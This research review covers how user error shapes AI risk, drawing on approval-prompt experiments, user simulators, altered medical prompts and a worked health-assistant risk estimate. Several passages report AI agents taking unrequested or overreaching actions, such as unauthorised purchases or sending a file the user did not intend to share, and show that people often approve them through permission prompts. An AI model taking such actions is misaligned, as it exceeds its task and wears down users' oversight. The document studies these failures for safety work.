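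Yan's experiment also uses "unsafe" in a weaker sense. In 88% of cases, participants approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, and many would probably have welcomed it. Excluding that action lowers the approval rate for unsafe actions from 40% to 32%.

For an ordinary prompt, the chance that a user approves a dangerous action could be anywhere from about 30% to 95%, and the upper part of that range is more plausible for long sessions. Even this wide range rules out the assumption that a user who has to click "approve" will usually catch the problem.

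Users report more careful checking in surveys than they show in experiments. In Salerno, Gao and colleagues' *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7% of 107 software practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them, and 20.6% that they approve them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers don't contradict the experiments, because reading a request is easier than recognising its danger.

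Developers who review an agent's code carefully may still approve some of its actions without close review. Among the developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed, 64% often approved at least one type of action this way, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. The figure was 70% among developers who had heard of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents, compared with 43% among those who had not. This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and face more prompts. Telling users about the risks may therefore do little to make them review actions more closely.

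In records of real work, users approve a larger share of what agents produce over time, but the records don't show whether this is a mistake. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, followed 400 people who reviewed agent-written code and found that their approval rate rose from 30.5% in the first half of their reviews to 36.6% in the second. The reviewers may have grown careless, or the code may have improved.

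### Better prompts, fewer prompts or a later check

Users approve fewer unsafe actions when the approval prompt gives them more information. In one scenario from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send report.csv, and nothing in the request shows that the file contains the raw invoices. Across all the scenarios, showing the exact details of the action lowered unsafe approvals from 55% to 43%, and adding the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps lowered them to 33%. A statement of the action's overall consequence brought them to 24%, though this last drop could be due to chance. People with the fuller prompts also took about twice as long to decide, and they may not tolerate that delay a hundred times a day.

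Yan's results don't support asking users less often as a way to improve their checking. In one group, a model approved eight harmless actions and left the other ten to the participant, including all seven that overstepped the task. Participants approved 46% of those seven, compared with 40% in the group that had to judge all 18 actions. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so asking less often might still help in long sessions. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

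Users could also let the agent finish and inspect the result. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers finished code from an agent, some of it with defects that the supplied tests did not reveal. The programmers fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 on the others. Users can still fix defective code after inspecting it, but inspection comes too late to stop an agent from deleting a database or sending an email.

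## Can simulated users and altered prompts stand in for people?

Most of the error rates in the last three sections come from experiments with people, which are slow. Bean and colleagues finished collecting their data on medical advice in October 2024, but *Nature Medicine* did not publish the results until 2026. Developers release new models every few months, so a study like this can be out of date by the time it comes out.

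Large experiments with people are also expensive. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, paid $5.33 per conversation when a person got help with a maths problem and $6.50 when a person wrote a document. A simulated conversation cost about 10 cents. At those prices, the 3,000 participants needed to detect an error that affects 1 user in 1,000 would cost $16,000 to $20,000 per scenario, compared with about $300 for 3,000 simulated users.

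As a cheap substitute for testing with people, developers can have a language model play the user, or alter a written question as a hurried or confused person might and see whether the answer changes.

### Building a simulated user

A simulated user needs a goal, some facts, a persona and a rule for when to stop. In τ-bench, a common test of customer service agents, the simulated customer's goal might be to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The agent has the airline's database and policies but not the customer's goal, so it has to ask for it. A program passes messages between the two until the conversation ends, then checks whether the database contains the right booking.

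The tester has to decide how much to tell the simulator. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) found that a simulator given a fully detailed goal repeats it, while one given no goal can't be steered towards a task, so they used a short summary of what the user wants. A medical test needs more detail, because otherwise the simulated patient would have to invent symptoms.

For the persona, Dou and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract profiles from real conversations. A profile could include what the person already knew, how long their messages were and how they reacted to suggestions.

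Simulating when a user would end a conversation is difficult because most simulators are models trained to be assistants, and they tend to keep chatting. Naous and colleagues instead trained a model, UserLM-8b, on the users' side of 343,951 real conversations with ChatGPT, including the point at which each user left. On a 0-to-100 measure of how well simulators ended conversations where real users had, UserLM-8b scored 64 and GPT-4o scored 1.

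Models trained as assistants also tend to help when they should not while playing users. In one test, the simulated user asked a quiz question, and the assistant said it was unsure and asked the user for the answer. As the simulated user, GPT-4o avoided giving an answer only 39% of the time, compared with 94% for UserLM-8b. A simulated patient with the same tendency could supply medical knowledge that a real patient wouldn't have.

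### Adding errors on purpose

Testers can build particular user errors into a simulation. To simulate a patient who omits a symptom, they can remove it from the simulated patient's notes and supply it only if the assistant asks about it. This is safer than telling the model to forget the symptom, because the symptom would still be in the prompt and the model could mention it. To simulate a false belief, the notes can state that the patient is sure the headache comes from stress, and describe what would change their mind. To simulate a user who accepts advice too early, the program can end the conversation at the first recommendation.

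Before each conversation, the program should also choose at random which errors the simulated user will make. A model instructed to leave out a symptom 30% of the time can't keep to that rate, because it has no record of its other conversations.

### Finding failures and counting them

One conversation is enough to reveal a failure, as long as the same failure could happen to a real person. If an assistant tells a simulated patient with a brain bleed to lie down in a dark room, the developer can read the conversation and fix the problem without knowing how many real patients would write the same message.

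Estimating how often failures occur is much harder, because the simulated users have to make each error about as often as people do and respond to the assistant as people would. Running more simulations reduces only the random error. If an agent succeeds 14 percentage points more often with simulated users than with people, that gap will remain after 100,000 conversations.

Naous and colleagues recommend simulation mainly for finding flaws that affect many users. They think that learning about experts or particular groups still requires working with those people. A simulator that is too cooperative can also miss failures.

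### Simulated and real customers on the same tasks

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulators play the customer in the same 165 τ-bench tasks, with the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, succeeding 77.8% of the time with the most favourable ones. A developer who relied on the most favourable models would expect the agent to fail about 22% of the time, compared with about 36% with people.

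The simulated customers were easier to serve. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short and 49% were polite, compared with 29% and 15% of people's messages. Simulators also tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers all at once, whereas a person might write only that they need help with a return. The people were playing a role too, so real customers could differ from both.

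*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent's average success rate can be similar with simulated and real users even when the simulation is far off on some tasks. The researchers chose 18 shopping tasks on which an agent had succeeded with simulated customers half the time on average. With participants in the United States, it succeeded 45.2% of the time. But its success rate with these participants was 30.8% on the tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers, and 39.0% on those where it had succeeded 60% of the time.

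Part of the gap on the hardest tasks comes from how the researchers chose them. They ran each task five times, and an agent with a 20% chance of success fails all five about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so some of these tasks were probably easier than they seemed. But a developer can't correct the results by subtracting a fixed number of points, because the simulation underestimated success on some tasks and overestimated it on others.

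The simulation also understated how often users were at fault. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. Users were responsible for 62% of the failures with people but only 40% of those with simulated customers. The samples are small, but a developer who relied on the simulation would put too much effort into the agent's execution and too little into helping users.

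The agent's success rate also varied by dialect. It was 50.6% with American participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% with those who spoke African American Vernacular English. The simulated results were off by an average of 11.7 points across difficulty levels for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A simulator that matched the average American would still overestimate the agent's success with the second group and underestimate it with the first.

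People also differ from each other by chance. On a similar measure, Zhou and colleagues found a gap of 8.1 points between two groups of participants and 9.6 points between people and GPT-4o. Because there are only 33 tasks on average at each level of difficulty, this measure can identify a bad simulator but can't show that a good one is as accurate as a second group of people.

### Does a more human style make the results more accurate?

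Naous and colleagues tested GPT-4o as an assistant on 65 coding and maths tasks. It scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. They regard the lower score as more realistic, and UserLM-8b did vary its wording and pace more, as people do, but no people attempted the tasks for comparison. Zhou and colleagues found that an agent's success rate on τ-bench was lower with UserLM-8b as the user than with people. They attribute this to the simulator's difficulty in following complex instructions. Some of its conversations began with the simulated customer claiming to be a customer service agent.

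Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, compared style and outcomes directly, using 483 conversations in which people had played τ-bench customers. Their method, CUE, turns a real conversation into a numerical summary of the user's behaviour, then turns the summary into written instructions for a language model. They compared it with PPol, which writes personas designed to be realistic, and RealUserSim, which extracts them from real conversations. These are the results with Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite as the simulated user:

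| Simulator | How easily a judge told it from a person (lower is better) | Gap from people in the agent's success rate | Gap from people in the share of failures caused by users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 0.38 | 21 points | 12 points |
| RealUserSim | 0.32 | 32 points | 62 points |
| PPol | 0.17 | 34 points | 67 points |
| CUE | 0.14 | 12 points | 6 points |

PPol made the simulator much harder to tell from a person but made its results less accurate. CUE improved both realism and accuracy, and it did equally well on outcomes when it generated new users instead of imitating observed ones. But its advantage depended on the underlying model. With Llama 3.1 8B, the gap in success rates was 35 points with CUE and 21 with no persona.

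Individual conversations were harder to predict. CUE's best score for predicting whether the agent would succeed with a particular person on a particular task was 0.62, compared with about 0.5 for guessing.

Listing the known differences between simulators and people in a prompt can also backfire. When Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks, some features of its messages became more human, but the average gap in success rates grew from 18 points to 29.

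Training a simulator may work better than prompting one. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports an average gap of 6.9 points on τ-bench for a trained simulator, compared with 18.8 for GPT-5.5. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) describes a successor to UserLM-8b that was trained to evade a detector of simulated conversations. Evading the detector is evidence that the simulator's style is natural, but its outcomes still need a separate comparison with those of real people.

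### Do simulators rank assistants correctly?

A developer choosing between two assistants may only need to know which is better. Dou and colleagues collected 909 conversations between 107 people and nine assistants, then checked whether ratings based on simulated conversations ranked the assistants similarly to ratings based on the real ones. Adding user profiles to the simulation raised the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, from 0.61 to 0.77 for maths tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing documents.

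The correlations for writing are less impressive than they look because people rated seven of the nine assistants about equally and the other two lower. A simulator that identified the two lower-rated assistants and ordered the rest at random would get an average correlation of about 0.52. The profiles also came from the conversations that the simulations were supposed to reproduce, so the method might do worse with new users.

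The choice of simulator could determine how assistants of similar quality rank. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model playing the customer, the same agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. Two companies that test their agents with different simulators can't meaningfully compare scores that are a few points apart.

### Altering the message

Testing with altered prompts is simpler, because nobody has to play the user. The tester changes one feature of a written message and compares the answers. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered questions from cancer patients and posts from a medical forum in nine ways. They asked four models, including GPT-4, whether the patient should manage at home, see a clinician or have a test or referral. They then measured how much more often the advice changed when the message was altered than when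 it stayed the same.

They also tested seven of the alterations on exam cases, in which a simulated patient described the symptoms and the model had to name the disease. All figures in the table are in percentage points.

| Alteration | Change in advice about managing at home | Patients wrongly told to manage at home | Fall in diagnostic accuracy in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful, dramatic language | 12.9 | 5.9 | Not tested |
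| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 2.3 | Not tested |
| Patient's gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 | 7.4 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 | 6.5 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 | 9.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 | 7.2 |

Accuracy fell by suspiciously similar amounts whether the alteration was extra spaces, capital letters or a change of gender. Something common to all the altered runs may have contributed, such as the way the researchers processed the text. They could check by putting unaltered cases through the same process.

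Colourful language had the largest effect on advice, but a language model wrote the colourful versions and may have changed the medical facts by accident. To address this, a follow-up by Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Sense and Sensitivity*, also put the cases to ten physicians. On the original cases, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority view 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than individual physicians did. Colourful language lowered its accuracy by 10.1 points. The researchers then looked only at cases in which the alteration had not changed the physicians' majority recommendation. Averaged over four alterations, accuracy still fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o and 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B, while the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8.

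The two studies found errors in different directions. In the first, altered messages tended to produce advice to seek less care. In the second, most models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and the alterations often made this worse. The models and cases differed, so a developer can't assume that an assistant will err towards caution.

Testers can also make a message vaguer without removing facts. *GAPS* (2025) describes a benchmark that replaces medical terms with everyday phrases, such as "kidneys not great" for reduced kidney function, or adds irrelevant details. An automatic check rejects any version that changes the medical facts.

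Omissions and false beliefs change the content of a prompt, and their effects can be very different. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's accuracy was fairly stable when exam questions lacked some of the patient's details, but fell when the prompt firmly stated a wrong opinion. Exam questions often contain several clues to the same answer, so this result doesn't mean that omissions are harmless in a short message from a patient.

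All these tests measure how much damage a feature does when it is present. A risk estimate also needs to know how often it is present:

added errors = share of messages with the feature × increase in the error rate

Suppose half of all messages contain typing errors and 5% contain colourful language. Based on the table's figures for patients wrongly told to manage at home, typing errors would add 0.9 bad answers per 100 messages (0.5 × 1.8), and colourful language only 0.3 (0.05 × 5.9). Developers can get the actual percentages from records of real use, except for omissions, which require a study with people.

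### Calibrating a simulator to people

A small human study can supply the missing rates and show whether a simulator reproduces them. For example, a developer might do this:

1. Choose 20 tasks and recruit 400 people, 20 for each task. At the prices Dou and colleagues paid, this would cost $2,100 to $2,600. Decide in advance which errors to count, such as omitting a key fact or accepting wrong advice, and set aside eight tasks and the 160 people who did them.
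2. Use the other 240 conversations to set the simulator's error rates.
3. Run the simulator on the eight tasks it has not seen, and compare its errors and outcomes with those of the 160 people.
4. Repeat the comparison with a smaller group of people whenever the assistant changes, and also when a different model plays the user.

The second step takes some arithmetic, because simulators don't follow instructions perfectly. Let h be the rate at which people make an error, c the rate at which the simulator makes it when instructed to, and s the rate at which it makes it anyway. The program should then give the instruction in a share d of conversations:

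d = (h − s) / (c − s)

If 40% of people omit a key fact, and the simulator omits it 90% of the time when told to and 10% of the time otherwise, then d, the share of simulated conversations that should include the instruction, is (0.4 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1), or 37.5%. If the simulator omits the fact more often than people do even when it isn't told to, d is negative, and the developer needs a different simulator.

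Simulated users should also combine errors as often as people do. Suppose 40% of people omit the fact and 50% accept wrong advice. If the program assigned these errors independently, 20% of simulated users would make both. But if 75% of the people who omit the fact also accept the advice, 30% of people make both errors. This is the same problem of dependence that engineers face, and here the developer can measure the dependence.

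Studies also need to define the outcome clearly. Zhou and colleagues' participants judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench's automatic check had marked as failures. Some participants were probably right, because the check can reject acceptable solutions, but others may have missed the agent's mistake. A study that recorded only their opinions would count any missed mistakes as successes.

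The fourth step needs people again because a new assistant can change how users behave. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. They also recommend using one set of human conversations to improve a simulator and a different set to evaluate it.

### Signs that the calibration has failed

The developer should set a limit for the gap between simulated and human results before seeing either set of results. If about 30% of the 160 people make an error, the margin of error is at least 7 percentage points either way. If the limit is 10 points, the simulator's error rate would have to be within about 3 points of the observed rate to pass clearly.

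A simulator can stay within the limit on average and still fail in other ways:

- It predicts the results of individual tasks no better than someone who assumes that every task has the average human error rate. The simulated patients in the Oxford study would have failed this test for naming conditions.
- It produces the right number of failures for the wrong reasons, for example by blaming the agent for failures that users usually cause.
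- It is too optimistic about one group of users and too pessimistic about another.
- It prefers one assistant, but people do better with the other.

Any of these would rule out using the simulator to estimate how often failures occur, although it could still help to find them.

Even a simulator that passes has been checked only for common errors, because a group of 160 people would probably not reveal an error that affects 1 user in 1,000.

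## How could user error be built into a pre-deployment risk estimate?

A developer that has measured how often people leave out facts or accept wrong answers still has to combine those rates into an estimate of how often the assistant will do harm. Most published pre-release tests do neither, because they count only the model's errors.

### What developers and governments measure now

OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra in long conversations about mental health with simulated users and measures the share of the assistant's messages that comply with policy. Anthropic has Claude continue real conversations in which people expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, then scores Claude's replies. These tests are valuable, but a frightened person can still misread a message that complies with every policy.

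Tests of agents have a similar gap. OpenAI's agents follow a confirmation policy, which lists situations where they must get the user's approval before continuing. In deliberately difficult workplace tests, the policy lowered the rate of misaligned outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases, from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. The protection depends on how users respond. If every outcome that the policy prevented for Sol became a question, and users approved 86% of those questions, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, the rate would rise back to about 17%. Real users would probably refuse an unwanted purchase more often than an obscure command, but someone would have to measure that.

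OpenAI's Deployment Simulation method is the closest thing to a forecast of real-world error rates. Before releasing a model, the company replays past conversations using the new model and counts the undesirable replies. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that the method predicted the direction of change 92% of the time for categories of misbehaviour whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5.

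Replayed messages have a big advantage over a benchmark because real users wrote them, so they leave out facts at a realistic rate. But whoever grades the new reply can't see what the user left out, so advice to rest in a dark room may look fine. The recorded user also can't answer any question the new model asks, and the conversation seldom shows what the person did next. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally cannot get access to private conversations.

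NIST, the US standards institute, does put ordinary people in its tests. Its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) combines prewritten prompts, red-teaming and field testing, in which people use an application for an everyday task. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, describe a pilot with seven applications from five organisations. These are three of the results, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk:

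| Application and task | Prewritten prompts | Red-teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, planning a trip | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B, discussing a TV series without spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C, planning a meal | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Applications A and B looked riskier with people than with prewritten prompts, while C looked safer. C may have looked safer because the few prewritten prompts about meals included a nut allergy, coeliac disease and a request for meat "the more raw, the better", whereas field testers asked about their own diets.

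ARIA's questionnaires could help to produce probabilities, although its scores are not probabilities themselves. After planning a meal, testers answered whether the application had given them information that conflicted with their dietary restrictions, and how likely they were to prepare the meal. Annotators separately judged whether the application had broken its rules. NIST (2025) could compare the testers' answers with the annotators' judgements to estimate how often people notice a bad answer and how often they intend to act on one. However, intentions are a weak substitute for behaviour, and in 111 of 741 judgements the annotators could not decide whether the application had broken a rule.

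NIST has published a draft framework for organisations that want to design their own evaluations. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method. A developer could use the framework to design an evaluation that includes user error.

Researchers have also proposed applying probabilistic risk assessment, a method used in nuclear engineering, to AI. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), assessors trace paths from a system's capabilities to harm in society, place the likelihood and severity of each path in a coarse band, such as an order of magnitude, and document every assumption. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found no consensus on what state-of-the-art risk modelling is, although the EU's code of practice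 for the most capable models calls for it. The paper covers catastrophic misuse and loss of control, so user errors such as a patient forgetting a symptom are outside its scope.

Jackson and colleagues also point out that classical risk assessment requires analysts to specify failures in advance, which is rarely possible for a system that people use for all kinds of tasks. It is easier for a single, well-defined task.

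### A worked example

Suppose a company is about to release a health assistant and wants to know how often someone with a sudden, severe headache will fail to seek emergency care after consulting it. The estimate needs five inputs:

| Input | Meaning | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| q | The user leaves out a decisive fact | 0.30 | 9 of 30 Oxford conversations |
| m₁ | The advice is wrong when the fact is missing | 0.40 | Assumed |
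| m₀ | The advice is wrong when the fact is there | 0.05 | Assumed |
| h | The user follows wrong advice | 0.70 | Assumed |
| r | The user ignores right advice | 0.20 | Assumed |

The values are only for illustration. Even q comes from a mixture of medical scenarios, not all of them emergencies.

The chance that the advice is wrong, w, is

w = q·m₁ + (1 − q)·m₀ = 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.155

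The user then takes the wrong action either by following wrong advice or by ignoring right advice:

P(wrong action) = w·h + (1 − w)·r = 0.155 × 0.70 + 0.845 × 0.20 ≈ 0.28

A test that gave the model the full facts would have found an error rate of 0.05. Omissions alone triple that to 0.155, and what users do with the advice nearly doubles it again. The event tree has three paths to a wrong action:

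| Path | Calculation | Users per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the fact, gets wrong advice, follows it | 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.70 | 84 |
| Gives the fact, gets wrong advice anyway, follows it | 0.70 × 0.05 × 0.70 | 25 |
| Gets right advice, ignores it | 0.845 × 0.20 | 169 |
| Total | | 278 |

The calculation assumes that everyone who rejects wrong advice does the right thing. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, about a quarter of the people who rejected a wrong answer gave a different wrong one. Allowing for that would raise the total from 278 to about 290.

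It also treats leaving out the fact and believing the wrong advice as independent. If users who left out the fact followed wrong advice 90% of the time, the total would be about 302.

### Which input matters most?

The sampling uncertainty in q, which comes from only 30 conversations, has surprisingly little effect: it moves the result only between 0.25 and 0.31. Changing each input on its own gives:

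| Input | Range | Chance of a wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| r, ignoring right advice | 0.07 to 0.33 | 0.17 to 0.39 |
| m₁, wrong advice without the fact | 0.20 to 0.80 | 0.25 to 0.34 |
| h, following wrong advice | 0.25 to 0.80 | 0.21 to 0.29 |
| q, leaving out the fact | 0.17 to 0.48 | 0.25 to 0.31 |
| m₀, wrong advice with the fact | 0.01 to 0.15 | 0.26 to 0.31 |

The range for r comes from Shaw and Nave, whose participants did not follow a correct answer between 7% and 33% of the time, depending on the experiment. The range for h runs from about 25%, the rate at which clinicians accepted a wrong diagnosis of a heart rhythm, to 80%, the rate in the puzzle experiments. The ranges for m₁ and m₀ are guesses.

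The input r matters most in this example because most people get right advice. Research on over-reliance concentrates on h, so a developer who followed its priorities would measure the less important input first. With 200 participants who all received right advice, the developer could estimate r to within about 5.5 percentage points, which would narrow the result to between 0.23 and 0.32. The developer would have to define "ignoring" carefully, because someone who is told to call an ambulance but takes a taxi to the emergency department has neither followed the advice exactly nor ignored it.

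The measured m₀ also depends on how accurately the researchers judge the advice. If the true m₀ is 0.05 and a reviewer wrongly marks 5% of good answers as bad, the measured value will be nearly 0.10.

The estimate is 0.08 with all five inputs at their favourable ends and 0.55 with all five at their unfavourable ends. The true value is unlikely to be at either extreme, but the spread supports Wisakanto and colleagues' preference for coarse bands when an analyst reports a total risk. Bands are less useful for choosing between designs. Lowering the chance of a wrong action from 0.28 to 0.25 would help 30 people in every 1,000, but both values fall in the same order-of-magnitude band.

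### From wrong actions to harm

A user who takes the wrong action may still correct the mistake before being harmed. People who ignored right advice have read that they might need an ambulance, so they may reconsider if the pain gets worse. Those who followed wrong advice have been reassured, so they are less likely to reconsider. Suppose half of the first group correct their mistake in time, but only a fifth of the second. About 171 of the 1,000 users then fail to do so, split almost equally between the two groups, although the first group started out much larger. If a tenth of those 171 suffer serious harm, the risk of serious harm is about 17 in 1,000 consultations.

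The total harm depends on how many people ask. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. Most of their questions are not about emergencies, and some are about insurance or healthy habits. If one in 10,000 of these people asked about an emergency like this one, that would be 23,000 people a week. At a rate of 17 serious injuries or deaths per 1,000 people, there would be about 390 a week.

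That total is only as accurate as the guess of one in 10,000, which OpenAI could replace with a count from its own records. It would need to count consultations rather than messages, because multiplying a rate per consultation by the number of messages would overstate the harm several times over.

Repairs should also be prioritised by how often users encounter each fault. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites a study of nine IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many failures as removing 100 of these rarer faults.

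The figure of 390 includes people who would have come to harm without the assistant, so whether the assistant adds or prevents harm overall depends on how people would fare without it. Suppose that 30% of people with this headache would take the wrong action if they had only a search engine, and that 40% of them would recover. About 18 in 1,000 would suffer serious harm, or 414 a week, so the assistant would prevent about 20 cases a week. If only 25% would take the wrong action without it, the assistant would add about 50 cases a week.

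The Oxford study is not precise enough to settle this. It found no measurable difference in how well people chose a health service with or without a model. But each group gave about 600 answers, so a real difference of five points in either direction would fall within the margin of error.

The right comparison also varies with time and place. According to OpenAI figures reported by DHInsights, about 70% of health conversations take place outside normal clinic hours, and more than 580,000 messages a week come from communities over 30 minutes from a hospital. People in these situations have fewer alternatives, so the assistant is more valuable to them. But they also have fewer chances to recover from bad advice, because no clinic is open to correct it or an ambulance takes longer to arrive. An analyst who used daytime figures from a city would misjudge both the assistant's value and the chance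 of recovery.

### Different users, different risks

An average can hide a group at much higher risk. Suppose that a fifth of users leave out the decisive fact 70% of the time, follow wrong advice 90% of the time and ignore right advice 35% of the time. For everyone else, the rates are 20%, 65% and 16%. The average rates and the overall chance of a wrong action, 0.28, are almost the same as in the original example, but the chance of a wrong action is 0.51 for the first group and 0.22 for the second.

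Zhao argues that reliability should therefore always refer to specified users and conditions of use. Reliability also depends on the mix of tasks. In an evaluation that Zhao cites, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. Someone who asked nine questions of the first kind for every one of the second would get correct answers 87% of the time, compared with 73% for someone who asked both kinds equally often.

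A developer could calculate the risk separately for a few groups that are likely to differ, such as older people or those writing in a second language. Each group would need its own measurements, at least of the inputs that matter most. Where the groups are too small for separate measurements, Zhao suggests statistical models that also use data from the other groups to estimate each group's values, without assuming that the groups are identical.

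### Should tests judge the person and the AI together?

Including the user in a risk estimate doesn't always make an AI system look worse. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, criticises a laboratory safety benchmark whose creators judged current models unsafe because none identified more than 70% of hazards. People already look for hazards in laboratories, but they get tired and overlook things. Radpour thinks the important measure is how often the person and the AI miss the same hazard.

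Suppose a person misses 20% of hazards and an AI misses 30%. If their errors are independent, both miss 6% of hazards (0.20 × 0.30). An AI that fails the benchmark's standard would then cut missed hazards by more than two thirds. For a tired person who misses half the hazards, the joint rate would be 15%, a drop of 35 percentage points rather than 14. Radpour also cites clinical research in which AI support lowered the rate of diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%.

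The 6% depends on independence, and Radpour acknowledges that the most dangerous situation is one in which people defer to the AI's mistakes. The THERP equations show how much is at stake if the AI checks first and the person then relies on its answer to some degree:

| Dependence | Person misses a hazard that the AI missed | Both miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 20% | 6% |
| Moderate | 31% | 9% |
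| High | 60% | 18% |
| Complete | 100% | 30% |

Under high dependence, the AI lowers the person's own 20% miss rate by only two points. Under complete dependence, the person stops looking, and the pair does worse than the person alone. The pair breaks even with the person alone when the person misses two thirds of the hazards that the AI missed. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists went wrong in 80% of cases with a wrong suggestion and very experienced ones in 55%. The task was different, but the first rate is above two thirds and the second is below it, so the same tool could make an expert safer and a novice less safe.

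The order of the checks also matters. If the person checks first and the AI second, high dependence gives 13% instead of 18%. An organisation can therefore keep some of the benefit by having people record their own findings before they see the AI's.

Radpour also assumes that people act on every hazard the AI finds. If they dismissed a quarter of its correct warnings about hazards they had overlooked, the failure rate under independence would rise from 6% to 9.5%. People would learn to dismiss correct warnings if false alarms were frequent, though Radpour treats false alarms as a minor nuisance compared with missed hazards.

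Radpour is right that a 70% threshold for the AI alone reveals little about the safety of a laboratory. The argument applies less well to someone asking a health assistant about a headache. A laboratory worker and an AI can each inspect the same experiment, but a health assistant has only what the user types, and the user often can't judge the reply. The user's omission can cause the assistant's error, so the two are more like consecutive steps than separate checks.

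### Using the estimate to decide

A release decision needs a criterion that the assistant could fail. In Zhao's hypothetical example, the developer of a customer support assistant accepts a version only if the upper 95% confidence bound on its rate of serious failures per conversation is below 2.5%. The developer would meet this criterion with 119 independent test conversations and no serious failures, or 188 with one. Repeated conversations with the same few people would provide less evidence.

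The health assistant in the example would fail such a test by a wide margin, but so would the search engine it might replace. For tasks that people already do badly, it makes more sense to require that the assistant leave users no worse off than their usual source of information, within a stated margin. If both have a failure rate of about 28%, a trial needs roughly 1,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of showing that the assistant is at most five percentage points worse. Narrowing the margin to two points takes about 6,200 per group, which a developer can afford for only a few of the most serious tasks.

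The model is more useful for choosing what to improve. Starting from 278 wrong actions per 1,000 users:

- A model that never erred when it had the full facts would prevent about 18.
- Questions that halved the rate of omissions would prevent about 26.
- Clearer advice that halved the rate at which users ignored it would prevent about 85.

These figures don't include side effects, such as users giving up when the assistant asks questions first, but the same model can include them. If half of those users then did the wrong thing, the questions would still help overall as long as no more than about one user in ten gave up.

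Clearer advice may also persuade more people to follow the assistant when it is wrong. If r fell from 0.20 to 0.10 but h rose from 0.70 to 0.90, wrong actions would still fall from 278 to 224 per 1,000. However, a larger share of the remaining errors would come from people who had been wrongly reassured, and they seldom recover. With the recovery rates assumed earlier, the number who fail to recover would therefore fall only from 171 to 154. The assistant should be most insistent when it recommends emergency care, where following the advice needlessly means a wasted trip, and more tentative when it recommends staying at home.

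### How long the estimate lasts

OpenAI reports that the share of ChatGPT's health responses with at least one suspected factual error fell by 71% in two months. An estimate of w made before such an improvement would soon be far too high. But if wrong advice in the worked example fell by the same proportion, the chance of a wrong action would fall only from 0.28 to 0.22, because users would ignore right advice as often as before.

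Their habits would probably change too, because people who find an assistant reliable may follow its advice more often, whether it is right or wrong. With the improved model, if r were 0.10 and h were 0.90, the chance of a wrong action would be about 0.14. If the same people also described their symptoms less carefully, some of that gain would disappear. The direction of these changes is hard to predict, which is a good reason to measure them.

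An estimate should therefore come with an expiry date and a list of changes that would invalidate it sooner. Zhao's list for the assistant itself includes the model, its hidden instructions, its filters and the sources it searches. A change in who uses the assistant, or what they ask, can also invalidate the estimate, even if the software stays the same. A change in the graders or their instructions can alter the measured risk without any change in the real risk.

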